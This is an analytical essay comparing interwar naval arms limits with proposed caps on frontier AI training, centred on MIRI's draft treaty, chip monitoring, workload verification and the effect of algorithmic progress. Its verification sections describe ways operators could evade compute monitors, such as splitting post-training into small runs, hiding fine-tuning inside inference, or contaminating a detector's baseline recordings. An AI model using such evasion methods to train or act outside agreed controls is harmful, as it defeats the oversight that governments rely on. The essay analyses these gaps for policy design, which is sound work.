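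### How long Japan's lead lasted

If leaving the treaties had given Japan a large head start, the head start should show in the new battleships. The table compares the battleships that the original Washington schedule would have let the three navies lay down with the ones they built.

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keels due 1931–39 under the 1922 schedule | 15 | 15 | 9 |
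| Keels laid 1937–39 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Keels laid 1940–41 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| New battleships completed by 7 December 1941 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| New battleships completed by the end of 1944 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

Japan went to war with no new battleships in service. *Yamato* and *Musashi* were larger than any American battleship, but Japan completed only those two. It converted a third ship of the class into an aircraft carrier and scrapped a fourth on the slipway.

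Japan's real advantages in December 1941 were that it could concentrate its fleet in one ocean, had six large carriers with experienced crews, and had built closer to its treaty limits in the early 1930s than the United States had.

In July 1940, a month after France fell, the US Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which authorised a 70 per cent increase in the navy's combat tonnage. Maiolo describes it as a winning move that no other naval power could match. *Essex*, the first of a new class of large carriers, entered service on the last day of 1942, and sixteen more had followed by the end of the war. Japan could not replace its losses nearly that fast.

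Matthew Costlow points to Japan's fear of this growth as a reason it attacked when it did. Maiolo thinks Japan's shrinking access to oil and other raw materials mattered much more. The two pressures worked together, since a country running out of fuel had even less reason to wait for its rival to finish building. Japanese leaders were worried about the vast fleet the Americans would have in 1943 and 1944. Earlier American compliance with the treaties may have delayed that fleet, but Japan had limited time to act because the Americans were now building.

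### Did the holiday store up a surge?

The wartime growth of the American fleet can suggest that navies that cannot build for fifteen years save up their plans, money and new techniques, and then build so fast that the building holiday achieves little or even makes the eventual race more intense.

Britain is the best example of a navy rushing to build once the holiday ended, laying down five battleships in the first seven months of 1937. The United States and Japan moved more slowly. The United States laid down one battleship in 1937 and one in 1938, while Japan waited ten months after the holiday ended to lay down its first and started its second in March 1938. The large American programme came three and a half years after the limits expired, and the German victories in Europe explain its timing much better than the end of the treaty does.

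The three powers also never caught up on the battleships they had missed. Under the 1922 schedule they would have begun 39 between 1931 and 1939. They began 14, and another eight in 1940 and 1941. The war lowered this number as well as raising it, because Britain stopped work on two battleships to free labour and steel for more urgent ships. But even before September 1939, the three powers were far behind the old schedule and showed no sign of catching up.

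Individual ships grew once the limits were gone, but by less than it seems. *Yamato* was nearly twice the old cap, but only about 30 per cent larger than the battlecruisers Britain had ordered in 1921. Designs had more than doubled in size in the fourteen years before the Washington conference, so 30 per cent in sixteen years was slow growth. Most of the other battleships begun in 1937 were smaller than those the powers had given up.

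Land armaments offer a useful comparison because, as Mawdsley notes in the same volume as Maiolo, governments reached no major agreement on them in the 1920s or early 1930s. Yet Soviet defence spending rose by 340 per cent between 1932 and 1937, according to Maiolo's lecture. League of Nations figures show that military spending worldwide tripled between 1933 and 1936, while the battleship holiday was still in force. Spending could rise that much without a treaty having held it back first. Maiolo thinks the main restraint on arms spending had been the gold standard, which forced governments to control their budgets until it broke down in the Depression.

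The comparison is imperfect, since Germany's army had also been under strict limits and the army's growth alarmed neighbouring countries. But the naval building of the late 1930s looks like part of a general rearmament that would have happened with or without a pause in battleships. The holiday probably made the British rush of 1937 sharper, and it gave engineers time to develop better machinery and aircraft that navies adopted later. It also weakened the industry needed to build ships in any surge.

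Britain's last battleship, *Vanguard*, shows the effect of that loss. In April 1937, with the navy short of gun-making capacity, Admiralty officers suggested building an extra ship around four 15-inch turrets in storage. The turrets dated from the First World War and had come off two ships that the navy converted to carriers in the 1920s. *Vanguard* entered service with them in 1946.

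## Proposed limits on AI training beside the naval rules

Nobody has yet signed an agreement to halt frontier training. Some governments set legal thresholds by the size of a training run, but every rule that *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys, including the European Union's AI Act, only imposes duties on large runs. Proposals for an outright ban come mostly from private groups. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), named for the type of chip most AI developers use, compares eight proposals for international agreements.

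One of the eight is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its accompanying commentary cites the Washington treaty as a precedent for several clauses. MIRI claims only that such precedents show a clause is feasible, not that it would work.

### A size limit that works as a holiday

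The draft bans any training run of more than 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, which has a lower cap.

| | Naval treaties | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What they count | Ships, and tons of standard displacement | FLOP in each run, and chips at each site |
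| Cap on a new unit | 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns | 10^24 FLOP |
| Cap on the total | Fleet totals in the ratio 5 to 5 to 3 | None on runs or models |
| Existing units | Navies scrapped the ships on a list and kept the rest | Companies keep using their models |
| Changes to existing units | Up to 3,000 extra tons, for protection only | Up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training |
| Exceptions | Particular ships and years | Fields such as medicine and safety testing, unless the United States or China objects |
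| Notice | Prompt reports on new ships; under the 1936 treaty, details four months before any keel | Code, data and expected FLOP before any run above 10^22 |
| Checking | No inspections | Inspectors, chip registers and tracking of new chips |
| Duration | Until the end of 1936 at least | Until the danger has passed, possibly decades |

In naval terms, MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations is a qualitative limit, because a country could train any number of models below it, just as the 1936 treaty allowed any number of battleships. But MIRI's cap is much lower relative to what already exists. The 35,000-ton limit set in 1922 was about a fifth below the tonnage of the American battleships then under construction. The Chinese company DeepSeek used three times MIRI's limit to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it. The cap would therefore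 stop all frontier training and so act as a building holiday with no end date.

MIRI's commentary cites the 1922 treaty as a precedent for setting a cap below the current maximum. It says displacement limits forced navies to scrap dozens of ships, which confuses two rules. The treaty listed the ships each navy could keep, and navies scrapped the rest, whatever their size. The 35,000-ton cap applied only to new ships. MIRI's cap would also spare existing models, so the precedent fits MIRI's draft better than the commentary suggests.

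The draft's rules on improving existing models also resemble the naval rules on improving existing ships. The draft caps post-training at a tenth of the cap on a new model, and the 3,000 tons that could be added to an existing battleship were about a twelfth of the limit for a new one. The naval clause restricted the purpose of the changes, while the draft restricts the methods by allowing runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list. As written, the post-training cap applies to each run, so a developer might try to get around it with many small runs in a row. Inspectors could refuse any run above 10^22 FLOP, but smaller runs need no approval.

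The draft goes furthest beyond the naval rules in its notice requirements. No naval power ever needed a rival's consent to start building a ship, but under the draft a training run above 10^22 could not start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing. The version on the website If Anyone Builds It is looser. It treats 30 days of silence from the inspecting agency as approval, unless the agency asks for more time, and it allows exceptions by a two-thirds vote of the governing council instead of giving each member a veto.

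### Can FLOP do the work of tonnage?

Tons and FLOP are both proxies for something harder to measure. MIRI would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Naval architects, by contrast, could predict a ship's speed and protection from its plans. The treaties could also limit gun calibre, which was a better measure of fighting power than weight. MIRI's list of approved techniques is the nearest equivalent to a calibre limit, but it is little help in predicting how capable a model will be.

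Both units also need rules about what to count. Standard displacement, for example, left out fuel. For FLOP, the main difficulty is numerical precision, because chips can do arithmetic on shorter or longer numbers, and shorter ones take less work. The draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. If it used only the 16-bit equivalent, a developer could halve its declared total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

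NIPP (2026), from the think tank where Matthew Costlow works, objects to counting and capping AI, arguing that AI is a general-purpose capability rather than a class of weapons, and that countries compete over its inputs, such as computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This describes the competition fairly, but some of those inputs are easy to count. MIRI's draft would register chips and monitor the factories that make them, whereas the naval treaties never limited gun foundries or shipyards.

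Small overruns would matter less for a limit on training computation, measured in FLOP, than for a limit on ship tonnage. The warships that broke the limits were 13 to 40 per cent overweight. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a 40 per cent overrun is equivalent to less than four months of progress. A cheat would have to exceed the cap several times over to gain much.

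A large overrun could also be harder to detect afterwards in AI training than in shipbuilding. A rival could still measure an overweight ship such as *Gorizia* years after it was built. A finished model is a file of numbers that does not record how many operations produced it, so an inspector who arrived after the run would have to rely on logs or rerun parts of the declared training to see whether the results matched.

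### How quickly a hidden site could break the cap

The checks MIRI proposes start with the chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to find and register them, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

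MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The table scales those figures up in proportion. Large runs lose some efficiency, so the bigger sites would take somewhat longer in practice.

| H100s at the site | How hard to find, in MIRI's view | Time to reach 10^23 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Hard | 73 days | 2 years |
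| 100 | Possibly hard | 12 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 hours | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Easy | 17 minutes | 3 hours |

The first row shows a gap in the draft. A group of 16 chips could legally stay outside the monitored sites and still reach the limit for post-training an old model in about ten weeks.

Inspectors would have little time to act, even at the larger sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site could complete a forbidden run in little more than a day. *King George V* stood on its slipway for two years, so a rival had plenty of time to notice it and respond. Other governments would have to find an AI data centre before the forbidden run began.

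The low cap makes breaches quick, but it also makes a single breach less serious, because a run just over the cap would not produce a frontier model. MIRI set the limit below the level at which it expects models to be dangerous, partly to leave a margin. A run a hundred times larger would be closer to the frontier, but it would take 10,000 chips about four months and 1,000 chips more than three years.

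Some chips would be hard to trace. The research group Epoch AI used public sources to locate data centres holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about controlling new chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and three firms make the fast memory these processors need. Governments could monitor these companies or, as a last resort, halt production. If that worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that search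 to be the first measure to fail as violations come to require less computing power.

### Telling training from permitted work

A ban on large training runs could still let companies run their old models, so inspectors at a declared site would have to determine whether its chips were being used for permitted inference or forbidden training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that such a ban depends on telling the two apart.

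That study trained a classifier on chips' reports of their own activity. It used more than 1,400 labelled records, and 59 of its 93 training workloads were disguised as something else. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) instead measured the electric current a chip draws, which an inspector can do without relying on the chip's own reports. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports accuracies of 98 per cent for the first method and 97 per cent for the second.

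Both methods did worse against some disguises they had not seen before. The hardest to detect was a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model and was hidden among ordinary inference. Detection fell to 43 per cent using the chips' own readings and to between 48 and 88 per cent using the electrical current. A second test, which looked for the brief dip in current each time the model updates, brought detection back to at least 98 per cent.

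Kimpson took the opposite approach and taught a program to recognise only permitted work and flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training hidden in five different ways. In a day of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training inserted between periods of inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work.

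The monitor's weak point is the recordings of permitted work that set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training (18 samples) to the 28 minutes of recordings, the monitor missed every sample from one run in which training shared the chip with inference. It raised no extra false alarms and still flagged undisguised training, so an inspector who checked only these two things would have thought it was working. Kimpson used a single chip and a very small model, and did not test an operator who adapts to the monitor. The study is good evidence that training leaves a recognisable trace, but it does not show that inspectors could monitor a data centre with thousands of chips.

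Proving that no forbidden training run took place is harder than recognising one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a group of chips, so that the owner can show it ran nothing undeclared. The method does not cover chips the owner never declared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a similar problem with inference. AI companies already scan requests to their models for banned uses and could easily add AI research to the list, but proving to foreign inspectors that the scan covered everything would be much harder.

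All these methods depend on a detector being able to tell training from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this may become harder as the two converge technically.

### Inspectors and secrets

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait for better detectors, because American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's AI companies, with access to buildings, messages, code and records of computer use. Much of the evidence already exists, since many companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes. The article also argues that inspections would give away little, because rivals can already steal most of these companies' secrets. It cites as precedent the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads.

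Mark Daley, an AI researcher at Western University in Canada, is less sure in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He begins with the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They could not agree, so the treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. Daley expects a similar cycle with AI, in which fear of spying leads a country to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand even closer inspection. Better AI makes this worse because it can extract more secrets from the same data.

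The argument that secrets leak anyway is stronger for commercial secrets than for military ones. Daley notes that one data centre may serve companies, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so an inspector checking for a forbidden run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. The naval powers largely avoided this problem by counting the ships under construction from outside the yards and tolerating some cheating on weight. A government seeking an AI agreement might also have to accept some uncertainty, but it would know less about its rival's activity than the Admiralty did.

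Daley considers a more modest agreement that would not cap training runs. The United States and China would declare large runs in advance and let each other monitor them, much like the information exchange in the 1936 treaty. Both would have less reason to cheat because neither would have to give up a run, though a country that expected a decisive advantage from a secret lead would still have reason to do so.

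### Equal caps and unequal holdings

MIRI's draft would give the United States and China the same caps and the same veto instead of setting a ratio. This avoids a published ranking, which British officials had come to see by the mid-1930s as the most damaging feature of the naval limits. But a halt would preserve whatever lead one side had when it began, much as the Washington ratio preserved the ranking of 1921.

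The size of that lead depends on how negotiators measure it. Lennart Finke, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. In the Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use, at least 1.1 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips are attributable to China, or between 5 and 6 per cent. If negotiators copied Hughes and based shares on existing strength, China might get near-equality if they compared models, but far less than the 60 per cent that Japan resented if they counted chips.

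Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to slow down if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In an earlier essay for Lawfare, they wrote that a country in second place could face annihilation if it went to war against a rival whose AI had given it unassailable military dominance.

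The Japanese case supports part of this argument. The threat of American building helped persuade Japan to accept an inferior ratio, much as Goldstein and Salib hope throttling would persuade China. But that ratio still left Japan dominant in its own region, while second place in AI may not give China even regional security if Goldstein and Salib are right about the military stakes. Japan also accepted the ratio only for a limited period, and later refused to renew it. An open-ended halt like MIRI's would therefore require a bigger concession from China than Japan made.

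The bargain over *Mutsu*, which let the three largest navies add a few new ships, suggests a way to make a halt more acceptable. An AI agreement could let China finish one large training run to catch up before the halt began. The United States would have to give up its lead, a drawback MIRI already lists for its own plan.

### How an agreement would end

MIRI wants its agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Signs of that might include a long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and strong controls on misuse. MIRI thinks a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might be too short.

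Finke recommends a fixed term because nobody can yet say exactly what would make it safe to resume. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A party could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

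Finke warns that under any fixed term, developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the last years preparing. Japan and Britain both did this before the building holiday ended. AI companies could use the time to collect data, test methods in small runs and buy chips.

The four months' notice is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre to house them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about 4 months, and the fastest current plan for a very large one allows 12 months. With four months' notice, the parties could leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. Finke notes that this notice period is short by international standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that other researchers had studied.

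The calculation assumes a limit close to the size of today's frontier runs. At MIRI's much lower cap, an outsider would need only a modest site. The notice period is also meant to warn the other parties when one of them leaves, which Finke's scenario does not test. Japan's rivals had years of warning because battleships took so long to build. A country leaving an AI agreement would already have its data centres and could start a run as soon as the notice expired. MIRI recognises this danger. It says that destroying existing chips and the means of making them could delay a restart by a decade or more, but it chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing models.

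Parties to an agreement need a quick exit when they respond to an outsider, but they want a long warning before another party leaves. The naval powers dealt with outsiders through escalator clauses, as when they raised the tonnage limit in 1938. A similar clause in an AI agreement would let the parties respond to an outsider without ending the agreement, so they could require much longer notice of withdrawal.

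Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, and cites the relative success of the Washington treaty in support. The example is doubtful support, because any of the five powers could end that treaty without giving a reason. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, less than 13 years after signing, not after 24 years as Finke says.

### What governments are discussing

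Support for slowing AI development grew within the industry in 2026. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. By early October, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for a slower pace, according to Salib and Goldstein.

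The United States and China have agreed on much less. After a summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). They also planned a regular discussion of AI's risks and benefits, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

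Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved.

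No limit on training was announced at either summit. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead. That position rules out MIRI's draft for now, but it might leave room for advance declarations like those Daley describes, which would not cap anyone's training. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

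## Does a halt to new training runs halt progress?

Even if every government kept to a cap on training runs, AI would continue to improve. Algorithmic progress would let the same computation produce a more capable model. Companies could also improve existing models through post-training, spend more computation on each answer, or run many copies of a model on one problem. Navies did something similar, though more slowly, when they rebuilt old battleships and designed better ones within the 35,000-ton limit. Lennart Finke assumes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on computation would not pause AI development by itself. Aaron Scher of MIRI agrees in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, and wants governments to ban AI research as well.

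### How quickly a fixed cap loosens

If the parties capped training runs at 10^24 FLOP and training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after one year a run at the cap would produce a model that would have needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. After two years, a run at the cap would match one that would have needed 9 times as much compute at the start, and after ten years about 59,000 times as much (3^10 = 59,049). To hold models at the same level of ability, the parties would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year.

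The threefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared 231 language models by how well they predicted text, how much computation their training used and when they appeared. The computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. The data ended in 2023 and left out post-training.

Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one scale and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. Scher used a simpler method in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. For each score on an index of ten tests, Scher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less computation than any before them, and measured how fast the computation needed fell. The median was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 57-fold.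 Scher's own estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

As a check, Scher compared two models in the Chinese Qwen series that came out seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the computation to train and scored higher. Its training run would have fitted under MIRI's cap.

Anson Ho, who worked on some of these studies, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. One of Ho's papers assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. Ho's best guess for the rate, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

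The lowest estimate comes from a public contest, which Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* describes. Entrants compete to train a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as fast as possible on eight chips, with the data and target accuracy fixed. Efficiency has improved about 1.6-fold a year compared with the original 2019 methods.

The table applies these rates to a fixed cap. Its last column shows how long better methods would take to make up for a hundredfold shortage of computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) puts the largest runs of 2025 at 10 to 100 times 10^24 FLOP, so a hundredfold shortage is roughly the gap between MIRI's cap and those runs.

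| Yearly gain | Basis | Value of the cap after 2 years | After 10 years | Time to make up a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Contest with a small model and fixed data | 2.6× | 110× | 9.8 years |
| 3× | Language models up to 2023 | 9× | 59,000× | 4.2 years |
| 6× | Combined scale of many tests | 36× | 60 million× | 2.6 years |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 100× | 10 billion× | 2 years |
| 20× | Scher's estimate | 400× | 10 trillion× | 1.5 years |

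Nobody knows whether the faster rates could last for ten years, so those figures are calculations, not forecasts. The last column is less speculative, because with a rate of threefold or more, a developer who obeyed the cap could match the frontier models of 2025 within about four years.

Better methods also reduce the number of chips a violator needs. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep 16 H100 chips unmonitored. At first, a training run at the cap would take two years on those chips. If methods improve threefold a year, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 81 days by the agreement's second anniversary, and in nine days by its fourth. Hardware improves too. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year as the year before. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors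 would have to monitor a growing share of the world's chips, or a large share from the start.

### Would methods improve as fast under a cap?

Scher's figure measures how quickly developers learn to match an existing level of capability with less computation. Matching a level is easier than going beyond it, partly because a strong model can produce training material for a weaker one, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the ability of the model it learned from and needed only 3 per cent of the training computation. Under a moratorium, today's frontier models would remain available for distillation. Capped models could therefore approach the existing frontier quickly, but distillation would help them much less in passing it.

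Some methods also help only in large runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain the improvement in methods between 2012 and 2023, which earlier work had put at 22,000-fold. In small runs they could explain less than 100-fold, even after adding other researchers' results. Much of the rest came from switching to the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the run. For runs of only 10^16 FLOP, the researchers think methods may have improved as little as 20-fold in a decade, more slowly than hardware.

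This matters for a cap because companies enlarged their runs throughout the period. Some of the progress that seems to come from new methods may come from a few old ones that help more at larger scale, and that part would stop once runs stopped growing. However, the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so applying the result to a cap a million times larger requires a lot of extrapolation.

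*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works out the extreme case, in which a cap on training computation eventually stops progress. In the usual model, capability equals the quality of algorithms, A, multiplied by training computation, T, so capability can keep rising with A when T is capped. In the extreme case, better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T, so capability can never exceed T squared. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that this case describes the future. Researchers may have concentrated on methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to grow, and under a cap they would look for methods that suit small ones.

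The GPT-2 contest comes closest to testing this, because it fixes the data and chips and nearly fixes the model size. Progress in the contest was slower than most other estimates, but it did not stop. Gundlach roughly estimates that allowing for better data as well would raise the rate to about 2.2-fold a year. Some winning tricks may work only in the contest, and MIRI's cap would allow far larger training runs. A reasonable guess is that training methods would improve two- or threefold a year during a long halt, after a faster start while capped models learned from frontier models trained before it.

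### Improving the models that already exist

A company could put its effort into post-training instead of a new main training run. Ho's review cites a 2023 estimate that individual post-training techniques usually improved models as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation would have. It also cites a tenfold gain on science and mathematics tests from early reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. There is no reliable estimate of the yearly gain from post-training, because companies publish little about how much computation they use for it.

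These gains have often taken little computation. Scher thinks that post-training took less than a tenth as much computation as the main run for the great majority of models up to 2025, though a few used far more. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

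A cap on new models alone would not cover any of this. MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training would restrict the work that uses the most compute. For a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, it allows a single post-training run a thousandth of that size, which is still enough for many of the techniques that need less compute.

A training cap does not limit inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that new ways of using more computation at inference improve a model's abilities after training. The same amount of computation also achieves more each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on several tests. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, it found an efficiency gain of about threefold a year. Part of this came from newly trained models that were cheaper to run, so a moratorium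 would probably reduce the gain.

Inference can also substitute for training. The newer of Scher's two Qwen models took far less computation to train but cost more to use, because it wrote much longer answers. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that governments might have to monitor inference if longer running times made models dangerous. But he thinks that if running models this long took a lot of computation, it might be feasible only at large sites that inspectors were already watching.

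Running many copies of a model at once needs no new training either, but it helps only with work the model can already do. Tadepalli (2026) makes this point about AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students could replace one outstanding researcher, and that more copies of a weak model may likewise not add up to a strong one.

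Tadepalli's equations imply that if AI can do half of the tasks in AI research, even unlimited copies would raise total research output only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370-fold. Copies also have to coordinate, and Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI that progress may be limited by how well anyone can divide work among millions of virtual researchers and combine the results. Developers could train agents to cooperate better, but that would count as post-training, so a limit on post-training could cover it.

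### Experiments need chips too

People who expect a cap to slow algorithmic progress argue that researchers need computation to find better methods. Barnett's 2025 paper tested this by listing 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimating how much computation researchers used to develop each one.

About half of the innovations would still have been possible under a limit equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, or under a limit of eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation, since they were more efficient ways of doing the same arithmetic. The experiments that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. MIRI's draft would let anyone train without approval using less than 250 times that amount.

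These figures are probably too low, because they cover only the experiments in the original papers, not failed attempts or later tests at larger scale. The computation used to develop each innovation was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. On the other hand, researchers had plenty of chips in those years and could have used less computation. Barnett concludes that caps on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

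Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computation, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, a company short of chips can compensate by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If it is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips.

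Whitfill and Wu's first model gave an estimate of 2.58. Their second, which assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the latest models, gave an estimate indistinguishable from zero. The data are too limited to show which model is right, because there were only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much on research computation as on training.

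Even under the second model, a cap on the size of runs would not necessarily make experiments scarce. A cap shrinks the largest permitted AI model, and the experiments needed to improve it shrink too. A company with enough computation for one run of 10^26 FLOP could instead do a hundred at 10^24. Experiments would become scarce only if an agreement limited a company's total computation or if inspectors refused most of the runs that need their approval.

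Chinese companies are already short of chips. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually has a major release every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between releases to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that the company dropped a deal to use a data centre in Indonesia after the United States announced a rule against such access in November.

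Moonshot's expectation is weak evidence about a moratorium, because it is a forecast from unnamed sources and because a company that loses chips has less computation for everything, including its main training runs. It does suggest that a severe shortage would slow a capable developer by half or more without stopping it. The company may also have had help that a worldwide halt would remove, since nobody would be training stronger models for others to learn from. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that an American official accused Moonshot of distilling American models, though Nvidia's chief disagreed with the official's account.

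Because a cap might not slow research enough, MIRI's draft would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The naval treaties had no such rule. Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would probably need some restriction on research. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, and since few people can advance the frontier, a government would find it hard to recruit them for a secret project without being noticed. But states may refuse to open classified programmes, and Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

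### What would build up during a pause

If companies kept building data centres during a moratorium, they could start much larger training runs as soon as it ended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the computation used for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

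Suppose that during a two-year pause, available computation grew fivefold each year and training methods became three times as efficient each year. The first new models could then use 25 times as much computation, with methods 9 times as efficient. They would match what the old methods would have produced with 225 times the computation of the last run before the pause. Without a pause, the same growth would have reached the same level through several generations of models that people could have studied along the way.

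The real figure would probably be lower, since companies buy many of their chips to train future models and would have less reason to buy them during a pause. But the capacity would survive better than Britain's gun and turret works did during the building holiday, because data centres could still earn money from inference. The surge in naval building after 1936 is also a poor guide, because general rearmament explains most of it.

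A cap that held back progress well could make the jump at its end larger. In the extreme model, better algorithms help only in larger runs. If algorithms and computation both start at 1 and algorithms improve ninefold during the pause, capability stays at 1 while the cap holds, then jumps to 81 when companies can use nine times as much computation. In the usual model, capability reaches 9 during the pause and then rises to 81, so the final jump is only ninefold.

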